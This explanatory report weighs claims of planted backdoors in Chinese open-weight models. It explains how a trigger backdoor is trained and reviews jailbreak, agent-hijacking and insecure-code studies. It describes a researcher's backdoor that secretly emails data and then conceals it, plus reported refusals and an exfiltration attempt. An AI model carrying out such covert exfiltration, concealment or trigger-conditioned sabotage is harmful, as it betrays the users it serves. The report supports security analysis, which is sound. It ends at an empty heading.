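# Are Fears of Backdoors in Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Overstated?

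## What is the fear, and what do the skeptics reply?

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish AI models that anyone can download and run, and developers in the United States and elsewhere have built extensively on them. Some officials and security researchers fear that such a model could contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that someone deliberately added and that appears only when a certain cue is present. Skeptics think the fear is overstated. People on both sides tend to conflate three claims: that a backdoor is possible, that a particular model has one, and that somebody put it there on purpose. Showing that a backdoor is possible doesn't show that a particular model has one. Even when researchers find a harmful behavior in a model, it may be a training artifact, meaning an unintended result of training.

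### Weights, triggers and backdoors

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns the text it receives (the prompt) into the text it produces. The developer starts with random weights and runs enormous amounts of text through the model, while a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is close to what the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

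A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. People can then run it on their own computers, study how it works and change it to suit their needs, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) explains. Many call such models "open source", but the label is loose because the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves, as Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and customers send prompts and receive answers.

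Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model that writes code. Its programmers ask many times for a website's login code, and the code they get checks passwords properly, limits repeated guesses and issues password-reset links that no outsider can predict. Then one programmer makes the same request but mentions that the client is Brindle Freight, a fictional shipping company. The new code looks almost the same and passes the same tests, but it calculates each reset link from the time of day. Anyone who knows this can work out the link and take over an account. The company's name is the trigger, and the weakened login code is the backdoor. A trigger could also be a date, an odd phrase or a type of situation.

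Someone could build this backdoor by mixing two kinds of example into the training data: many ordinary requests with good login code, and a smaller number in which the name Brindle Freight appears and the code has the flaw. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it reproduces both patterns. The link between the name and the flaw is spread across weights that the model also uses for ordinary requests, so a reviewer cannot find it by searching the file for "Brindle Freight". A tester could expose the backdoor by typing the name, but would first have to think of it and then notice the flaw in the code.

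### Four other worries about the same models

Most public discussion of Chinese models concerns other dangers, and evidence for one of them often ends up in arguments about another.

The most familiar worry is about data. A person who uses DeepSeek's app, or a company whose software calls DeepSeek's servers, sends DeepSeek whatever the request contains. A single request to the company's V3 model can hold up to 100,000 words, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, and a startup that builds a coding assistant this way sends out pieces of its own code with every request. China's National Intelligence Law adds to the worry because it obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. But this risk comes from where the server is and who can read the data it receives, so it would exist even if the model's weights contained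 no backdoor.

Censorship is in the model itself. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, blocks subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Winnie the Pooh (a bear that Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping), according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Of the four worries, this one is the closest to a backdoor, because the developer intends particular subjects in the prompt to change the answer. But it isn't concealed, since Beijing openly requires such censorship and any user can observe it by asking about a blocked subject.

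Another concern is misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Chinese models seem to refuse less reliably. Fedasiuk reports that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1 model with common jailbreaking techniques (ways of wording a request to get around refusals), R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, versus 8 percent for comparable American models. That gap is serious, but it concerns users who want to harm someone else, whereas a backdoor harms the user.

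The last of the four is ordinary malicious code. A model download can include scripts and settings as well as weights, and some file formats allow a program to run when the user loads the model. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing AI models. Anybody can upload a model there, so the count covers far more than the big Chinese labs' models. Scanners can look for malicious code in the downloaded files, but they would not detect the Brindle Freight backdoor because it involves no such code.

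### Why running the model at home is only half an answer

Downloading the weights and running them on one's own machines is a good practical remedy for the worry about data. Weights are numbers, so they cannot send data anywhere. A separate program, which the user chooses, does the arithmetic with them. If the machine has no outside connection, the prompts stay on it.

Hugging Face itself relied on this in July 2026, after experimental OpenAI models broke into its systems. Its staff wanted AI help analyzing the attack, but commercial American models refused to process the real attack commands in the logs. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and no sensitive data had to leave the company's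 systems.

However, self-hosting could not guarantee that the analysis was sound. A backdoor is part of the model's weights, so a local copy would have it too. If GLM 5.2 had contained a trigger that made it omit certain stolen passwords from its findings (there is no suggestion that it did), running it in-house would not have helped. Self-hosting would not protect a firm from the invented coding model either. The model writes the weak login code on the firm's own machine, and the firm puts that code on the internet. The attacker already knows the flaw and needs no message from the model to exploit it.

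The problem gets worse when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as a command line or network access. Software may carry out an agent's commands at once, whereas a chatbot's answer does nothing until a person reads it and decides what to do. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around the model, the "harness", once it gives the model access to files or lets it run code. An agent with a backdoor could copy private files to an outside address when the trigger appeared. That would revive the worry about data, even on hardware the user had thought safe.

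Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, points to an agent's permissions and to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Both limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the model's weights contain. They help less when the agent does bad work within its permissions, since a coding agent has to be allowed to write code.

### How widely people use these models

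Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026). The figure comes from the platform's spring 2026 report, which put Chinese models ahead of American ones, according to the financial journalist 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. By the end of November, developers had built more than 170,000 other models from Qwen alone, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In South Korea, the share of new models built on Chinese ones rose quickly, from 1.2 percent of releases in 2023 to 49.3 percent of the 1,845 models that accounts there published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Ma's *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, takes those figures from a study by a Korean think tank.

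Downloads are a loose measure of use, though. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion, the class that includes the strongest, account for 1 percent. These shares appear in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the platform's summer report. Figures for actual traffic still support the same conclusion as the 41 percent figure. Hall reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, were Chinese and open-weight.

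Chinese base models are also used in American products, often without a label. Most of the American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were based on a Chinese model, again according to 华尔街见闻, although that count includes versions that only compress a Chinese model or adapt it to a certain chip. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of why American companies adopt these models. Drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, they found that use of the models was widespread and hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

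### Who holds the fear, and in what form

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser on China, set out the case at length in his April 2026 essay. He relies on research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. He argues that a backdoor is very hard for security teams to detect if they don't know what to look for, and that a compromised model can still pass the leading safety tests. Organizations that build on Chinese models without independent checks therefore inherit any flaws or deliberate backdoors the models might contain.

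Fedasiuk names no model that has a planted trigger. To show that the problem is more than theoretical, he cites Protect AI's count of suspicious files, which is evidence about a different danger. The result about 250 documents supports the claim that backdoors are possible, but it also suggests that an outsider could poison a model without the developer's knowledge by getting a modest number of documents into its training data. Fedasiuk partly concedes this when he writes that the difficulty of auditing AI software is a problem with the technology and not with China.

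His remedies are milder than his diagnosis might suggest. He opposes a blanket ban, arguing that copies of DeepSeek and Qwen are on dozens of sites and that a ban would catch thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. He prefers security standards for the platforms that distribute models, with records of where each model came from, automated scans for known signs of poisoning, and a certificate like those on electrical goods. He concedes that no certificate can guarantee the absence of a backdoor, but he wants to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers.

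Officials mostly state the fear in the same conditional form. The House committees found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) describes the reasons as mainly about data reaching China. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models but exempts national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), and its strongest claim about the models themselves is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

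### The four replies

Skeptics usually begin by pointing out that nobody has publicly demonstrated a planted trigger in any of the many major models Chinese labs have released, even though developers have downloaded them hundreds of millions of times. If labs planted triggers even occasionally, the skeptics argue, someone ought to have found one by now.

Skeptics also doubt that a lab would risk planting a backdoor. Chinese developers publish their weights partly to win acceptance abroad. In a 2025 interview quoted by Uren, Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, said that the company had to be open for the time being if it wanted people to adopt its models. A proven backdoor would destroy that acceptance, probably for every other Chinese lab as well. The lab could never withdraw the evidence, because other people would already have copies of the weights.

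Skeptics also argue that a published model is one of the worst places for a lab to hide something, because anyone can examine it. Outsiders can run the model millions of times in private, trace what happens inside it as it works, and compare one version with the next. Academics, security firms, rival labs and foreign intelligence agencies all have reasons to do so, and finding a backdoor would establish a researcher's reputation.

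Finally, skeptics argue that if unverifiable training is a reason to distrust Qwen or DeepSeek, it is equally a reason to distrust ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their most powerful models secret, so customers cannot verify how the companies trained them or inspect their weights. With the Chinese models, users can at least inspect the weights.

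## Has a planted trigger ever been found in a major Chinese model?

Viola Zhou of Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported in August 2026 that nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. US officials still cite backdoors, alongside censorship, as grounds for restricting those models. *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes Zhou's reporting. Nothing published between then and early December 2026 appears to contradict her finding.

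To make the case that a major Chinese model has a planted trigger, a researcher would have to start with weights the lab itself published, because anyone can alter a copy. The researcher would then need an input that reliably switches on harmful behavior the model doesn't otherwise show. Others could quickly check the result by downloading the same weights and entering the same input. Proving that somebody planted the behavior is harder, and might take training records or an insider's account. In some cases, though, the behavior itself would be nearly enough proof. For example, a model that emails private files to one fixed address whenever it sees a certain code name is unlikely to have learned that by accident.

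### Findings that sound like discoveries

Some published reports use the language of backdoors. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) uses "triggers" for politically sensitive words after which DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026) uses "geopolitical triggers" for a similar pattern in one of Alibaba's coding models. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere, a rival of Alibaba, reported that a Qwen model had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). These reports describe what the models did, but none shows by itself that somebody planted the behavior.

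American officials have also made serious accusations against Chinese labs that are unrelated to triggers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) from American models, in breach of the owners' terms of use. If the accusation is right, the labs took capabilities without permission, but that would not show whether the resulting models contain a trigger.

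The House committees' November report is more relevant, since one of its five main findings concerns model behavior that ordinary evaluations may miss. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says this finding rests on the research on weaker code and on the ability of Z.ai's newest model to build complete cyberattacks by itself. Neither is a planted trigger. But Bot Mutiny's writer had read only about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, and the full text of this finding begins on page 29, so the summary is weak evidence about what else the committees may have found.

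The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. Zhou's finding covers only publicly documented cases, and an intelligence agency that had found a trigger might keep quiet to protect its methods or to watch for someone using it. But officials who want to restrict Chinese models would gain a lot from announcing a proven case, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't have one.

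The security researcher David Kaplan looked instead for proof that a government had instructed its labs to install a backdoor. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) reports no public evidence that any state gives its labs a ready-made backdoor. He did document censorship. Chinese developers give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and the regulators test the model before its release.

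### What two security firms checked in DeepSeek-R1

If nobody has found a trigger, it matters how hard people have looked and with what methods. Security firms began examining DeepSeek-R1 within days of its release in January 2025. One of them, HiddenLayer, published its findings in *DeepSh*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers began with the program files that accompany the weights. To run the model, users needed these files and had to turn on a setting that allows downloaded code to execute on their machines. The researchers found "nothing overtly malicious or suspicious" in the code in DeepSeek's official repository, but warned that the files could change at any moment and that other people's versions might not be as clean.

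That is a useful result about ordinary malicious code, but it has almost no bearing on a trigger in the weights.

Martin and colleagues also compared digital fingerprints of files from R1 with those from DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. Three files matched exactly, which supported DeepSeek's statement that R1 has the same architecture as V3. But those files contain settings, program code and an index of where each weight is stored, not the weights themselves.

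The team also mapped the sequence of calculations in a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on R1's outputs. The map showed the same repeating patterns found in well-known models such as Llama and Mistral. This check could expose a backdoor built into the architecture as extra calculations, but it would miss one trained into the weights, because two models can carry out the same sequence of calculations with different weights. The team did not run the check on R1 itself.

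The rest of the examination consisted of prompts. Old jailbreaks worked surprisingly well, including one that had circulated for two years and that most newer models resist. The team also found signs of "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make a model produce random text or repeat its training data. These are a known fault in language models generally, but a tester who didn't know that might well mistake one for a backdoor, because a particular string sets off odd behavior, as a trigger would.

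HiddenLayer's researchers also found that R1 refused to say where Tiananmen Square is when asked in English, but gave the location when asked in Chinese. They caught this because they already knew which subjects Chinese censors care about and tried the same question in both languages. They would have had no such hint for a trigger that a lab had chosen in secret. They advised against using R1 in any production system, even on a company's own machines, until other security specialists had probed it further.

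Protect AI, which scans uploads for Hugging Face, scanned DeepSeek's unmodified R1 release as soon as it was published and found "no backdoors, remote code execution, or other vulnerabilities" in the files. The scan looks for hidden programs and suspicious structures but does not test how the model responds to different prompts, so the result does not prove that R1 has no hidden trigger. Protect AI tested the model's behavior separately by running a set of known attacks against it. The firm rated R1 high risk because so many of them worked, and warned that the model's outputs could be used to manipulate the actions of agents.

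### What the US government tested

The duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include assessing security vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems, so it would be a natural agency to search for triggers. But its published evaluations of Chinese models mostly measure other things.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models performed worse and cost more for similar results. They also complied with far more jailbroken requests and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

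The finding most easily mistaken for a backdoor is DeepSeek's vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material that an agent comes across while doing its job. In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details, all inside a simulation. The model failed to ignore the malicious instructions, but they came from the testers, not from anything planted in the weights.

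CAISI's next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI tested the model's skill at hacking, programming, science and mathematics, then asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This language test most resembles a search for triggers of all the tests in these evaluations, because the testers asked the same questions in different languages and compared the answers. But it could only detect differences caused by language. A search for hidden triggers would have to vary thousands of other things, such as company names, dates and job titles, and check for harms other than propaganda.

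CAISI has since tested newer releases. It ran DeepSeek's V4 on its own servers and measured the model's capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader and examines the model that Hugging Face used to analyze the July break-in. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so they tested what any user would get. They placed the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded. An automated system that searched for attacks tailored to the model needed more attempts than with other open-weight models, but fewer than with the closed American ones.

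GLM-5.2 therefore did well on the kind of test where DeepSeek's models had done badly. Its good scores aren't evidence that Z.ai planted no backdoor, because a model can resist all instructions from strangers and still respond to a trigger planted by its maker. DeepSeek's poor scores aren't evidence of a backdoor either.

These tests might have found a trigger by luck if a lab had chosen a common word as the trigger and it appeared in the test material. But the testers would also have had to notice the result, which is doubtful given how the tests were scored. In the hijacking test, CAISI recorded whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. In one of the programming benchmarks, it recorded how many test cases the model's code passed. The weakened login code in the Brindle Freight example would pass its tests, so the model would get full marks for it.

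### The argument over the DeepSeek evaluation

People still cite the dispute over CAISI's September 2025 evaluation in arguments about backdoors. Eric Hartford, a developer known for publishing modified open-weight models, criticized the report for containing no evidence of malicious code. To anyone worried about hidden behavior in the weights, this sounds like an important fact that the government failed to admit.

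Hartford seems to be right on the narrow point. CAISI alleges no malicious code or backdoor in its own summary of the results. Its report was also fairly cautious about the danger, saying that the growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk to application developers, to consumers, and to US national security", as quoted in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. They used "security" mainly to mean how easily outsiders could hijack or jailbreak the models.

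Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used stronger language when he introduced the results, saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Readers who saw "dangerous" next to "DeepSeek" and "national security" could easily conclude that the government had caught the company doing something underhanded. Hartford's criticism is a fair reply to that impression but a weaker reply to CAISI's actual results, because a model that obeys a stranger's malicious email is a real problem for whoever deploys it, even if its maker acted in good faith. The criticism also isn't evidence that DeepSeek's models are free of triggers, because the report contains no proof of a backdoor but its tests weren't designed to produce any.

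### Fakes and altered copies

Some malicious files have carried a Chinese model's name. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake Qwen2 model that someone uploaded to Hugging Face on March 27, 2026, under the organization name LQCTestingSpace. The settings file described a language model with 24 layers, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file that was supposed to hold them was only 10.2 kilobytes. Instead of weights, it held a short program that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. The people who discovered it reported it after three days and 108 downloads, and Hugging Face removed it.

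This was a real attack, but the upload contained no model, so it wasn't a backdoor in a Chinese model. The program ran as soon as a victim loaded the file, without a trigger in a prompt. Nothing in the account connects the upload to Alibaba. The attacker's server was a rented Amazon machine in Singapore, which reveals little about who was using it. The uploader used the Qwen name, presumably because people download Qwen models without much thought.

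A popular release quickly attracts many other versions, and such a file can hide in one of them. Martin and colleagues noted that ten days into the excitement over R1 in 2025, a search for its name on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models. Most were probably honest adaptations, but Protect AI marked several altered DeepSeek models as unsafe or suspicious, some because they could run arbitrary code when a user loaded them. It had found no such problem in DeepSeek's own files.

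An altered copy can also contain a genuine backdoor. To demonstrate the risk, Kaplan, a researcher at a security vendor, added one to a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen model on his desktop computer, using about 200 training examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the other half, a compound code, a test result or the word "confidential" triggered the model to email the data to an outside address, then give a helpful answer that never mentioned the email. The email tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine.

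 Anyone who reports a backdoor "in Qwen" therefore has to show that the file matches the one Alibaba published.

### The claim the record supports

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a planted trigger in the weights of a model released by a major Chinese lab. HiddenLayer, Protect AI and CAISI have all examined such models, but their methods could have exposed a trigger in the weights only by accident. Skeptics of backdoor fears therefore can't cite these examinations as searches that found no trigger.

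## Does weaker code for some customers count as a backdoor?

Three studies have come closer than those audits to finding a trigger. In each, researchers repeatedly asked at least one Chinese model for the same programs, changing only the description of the customer. Several models wrote less secure code for customers that Beijing opposes, such as a Uyghur group or an American defense contractor. This resembles the Brindle Freight example, and some people have called the results backdoors.

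A backdoor, though, is something a person plants on purpose. The three studies measured a context-dependent flaw, a change in the quality of a model's output when the prompt names a certain customer or subject. A planted trigger would produce such a flaw, but so could several innocent causes. The questions are therefore whether the flaw is real and, if it is, whether its pattern suggests intent.

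### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the largest of the three tests. Its researchers used the full DeepSeek-R1 model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's own app could affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and began each prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They extended that sentence in about 120 ways, for example by adding that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the code for security on a five-point scale. Checked against a person's grades for 85 of the same answers, it was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

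R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of about 8 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also led to significantly less secure code.

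CrowdStrike gives no margins of error, but its test design allows a rough estimate. It sent 50 tasks five times each for every wording, which makes 250 answers per wording. The Tibet result therefore means about 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. When 120 wordings are compared with a baseline, about six should also pass the usual significance test by chance. Chance alone would not favor subjects that China censors, which are the ones CrowdStrike names. But CrowdStrike lists all its wordings without the result for each, so outsiders can't check how many harmless phrases had a similar effect.

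The company also tested Western models. For two of them, with 70 billion and 120 billion weights, it reports how often they wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had no political content. It doesn't report how much the political phrases changed that rate, which would be more useful to know. R1 differed most clearly from Western models in its refusals. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of those cases, R1 called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" in its written reasoning, planned the program in detail, and then flatly refused to write it.

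CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association also made its code worse. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

At least one attempt to reproduce the result failed. In the post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a researcher in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tried two of the prominent triggers and a control phrase on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. The researcher also found none with simpler yes-or-no grading of the same kind of code, on a separate set of 282 security problems, or in tests of whether the triggers made R1 worse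 at programming in general.

This is only limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, a test would miss an 8-point gap more than half the time. The grader also rated 85 percent of R1's code as vulnerable without a trigger, compared with 19 percent in CrowdStrike's test. The two teams evidently used very different tasks or standards, and the high baseline left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The MATS researcher pointed out that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no security background. The effect CrowdStrike reported is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

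### Four Chinese models and a US government customer

Booz Allen Hamilton, a technology contractor to American defense and national security agencies, tested more models but scored far fewer answers. In May 2026 it gave coding tasks to Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an American control. It published the results in June as *What's in America's Code?* (2026).

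The main comparison was between a prompt that named no customer and one that said the code was for a US federal agency. When the prompt named the agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. DeepSeek V4-Pro's and MiniMax M2.5's scores also rose, one by 20 percent and the other by 5. Kimi, which Booz Allen rated the best performer overall, had no change in its score. Claude's score fell by 18 percent, meaning its code became safer.

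Claude's result deserves more attention than it got. Claude is an American model, and it also writes different code for a government customer, although in this case the customer benefits. Its 18 percent change makes changes of 5 and 20 percent in the other direction look less remarkable, and only Qwen3-Coder clearly stands out.

The sample is another reason for caution. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals, the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 customer descriptions, there would be seven or eight answers for each pairing of model and customer. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so some comparisons rest on more answers, but its charts have no margins of error. The headline comparison also can't separate the effect of an American agency from that of any government agency. Comparing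 the American agency with the Chinese government agency on the firm's list of customers would have been more informative.

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code the models wrote, and it says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning these models from government and critical infrastructure, and it advertises its own ability to test them. Summaries of its work made stronger claims. Booz Allen's own press release was headlined with the claim that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds like deliberate concealment, although the evidence was that standard scanners had missed the flaws. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), then listed Kimi among the models that write worse code for US government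 users. By October, Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (2026) was describing the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", although neither company had interpreted them that way.

### Qwen3-Coder and the defense contractors

Ben Luria works for Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for the organizations that use them. Hirundo's study is the narrowest of the three, but it measured security most convincingly. Its researchers repeatedly asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion weights, to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. They changed only the phrase that identified the customer in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.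 They counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the result didn't depend on another model's opinion of the code.

The model built 190 apps each for "a US defense contractor" and "a Chinese defense contractor". Attacks succeeded on 70 percent of the American contractor's apps and 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's, a difference of 11 percentage points, or about 21 apps. Because 11 is 19 percent of 59, Hirundo could also say that the American contractor's apps were 19 percent more likely to be hackable. Both figures are correct, but "19 percent more likely" doesn't show that most of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too.

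The gap is statistically significant, but only narrowly. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the true difference between about 1 and 21 percentage points. Hirundo reported two other gaps. Nearly 47 percent of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, against about 37 percent for neutral customers, according to Antipov's (2026) report on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*. When the prompt also told the model to write secure code, 74 percent of the 70 apps for the American contractor were hackable, against 59 percent of the 140 neutral ones.

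Hirundo measured these three gaps in different ways. It compared the American contractor with a Chinese one in one case and with neutral customers in another, and for the Hong Kong group it counted leaks instead of all successful attacks. There can be good reasons for such choices, but the more comparisons a researcher has available, the easier it is to find three that look striking.

The choice of task raises a similar problem. Hirundo picked the secret-storing service because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), which cites Hirundo's appendix. The selection can't have created the gap if Hirundo built all 190 apps afresh after that trial, but it makes the result a poor guide to what the model does on other tasks. Hirundo also chose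 the American and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases.

The study didn't test any American models. It compared Qwen3-Coder only with Hirundo's own edited version of it, so the results don't show whether Claude or GPT would also write a weaker app for one defense contractor than for another. It is also unclear whether anyone has reproduced the gaps. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions, but as of November 1 anoni.net had not found any outside replication or any response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

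### Four explanations and what each predicts

If Alibaba or DeepSeek had planted the flaw, they would presumably have wanted a weakness that worked reliably against the target, that they knew how to exploit, and that didn't affect friends. The results don't fit this well. The flaw was absent from almost a third of the American contractor's apps and present in more than half of the Chinese contractor's. The most common hole in Hirundo's apps was also an ordinary mistake, in which the app checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. This pattern can't rule out planting, because a patient saboteur might prefer a small rise in ordinary mistakes that would look like carelessness. But sabotage could then explain any result, so these results are little evidence for it.

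If the flaw is a side effect of political training, it should be worst for subjects that China censors, and it should appear in the same models that refuse to discuss them. CrowdStrike's results fit this pattern well. Booz Allen recorded a case that shows how the effect might happen. When its researchers asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defense software, the model's written reasoning quoted a rule against helping with military work. The model wrote the program anyway, but the code was buggier than usual and included six references to software packages that don't exist. A model that is partly inclined to refuse may do the job badly. However, the rule covered military assistance in general and didn't mention China's politics.

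*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of models' opinions, also suggests that such biases come from the later stages of training, when a developer shapes how the model answers. It found that models reacted to invented countries according to whether the name sounded English, Chinese, Arabic or Slavic. Nobody would have planted a trigger for an invented country such as "Zhaodong", so models evidently form associations that their developers never chose. The study did not test whether such associations make code less secure.

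Political training may cause a model to write weaker code for some customers, but it doesn't always have this effect. Booz Allen found that Kimi refused politically sensitive requests much as the other Chinese models did, yet it wrote no worse code for a US agency.

Some of the results could have nothing to do with politics, because language models respond to whatever is in their prompts, sometimes by writing less secure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) tested agents on code that already contained security holes. On 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++, the average difference between secure and insecure surrounding code was 35.4 percent, much larger than the gap between Hirundo's two contractors. On a separate set of 96 web tasks, the effect was only 3.4 percent. When asked for an explanation, the agents recognized the hole they had introduced in about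 70 percent of cases. So a model can write a flaw it is able to recognize even if no one trained it to do harm. If this explanation is right, American models should also show customer effects, in both directions, as Claude did in Booz Allen's test.

If the gaps are due to chance, they should shrink or vanish when somebody repeats the tests. The failed replication of CrowdStrike's work is consistent with this, although so small a test might have missed a real effect. Three companies found effects in the same direction in several models, which is evidence against chance, but their tests were not fully independent. Booz Allen used the same opening sentence as CrowdStrike, and Hirundo borrowed its neutral customer, a local football fan club, from Booz Allen. All three companies also had a commercial reason to publish a striking result.

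The weaker code most likely comes from a mixture of political training and ordinary sensitivity to prompts, with chance inflating some of the published numbers. Deliberate planting is the explanation with the least support.

### What editing the weights showed

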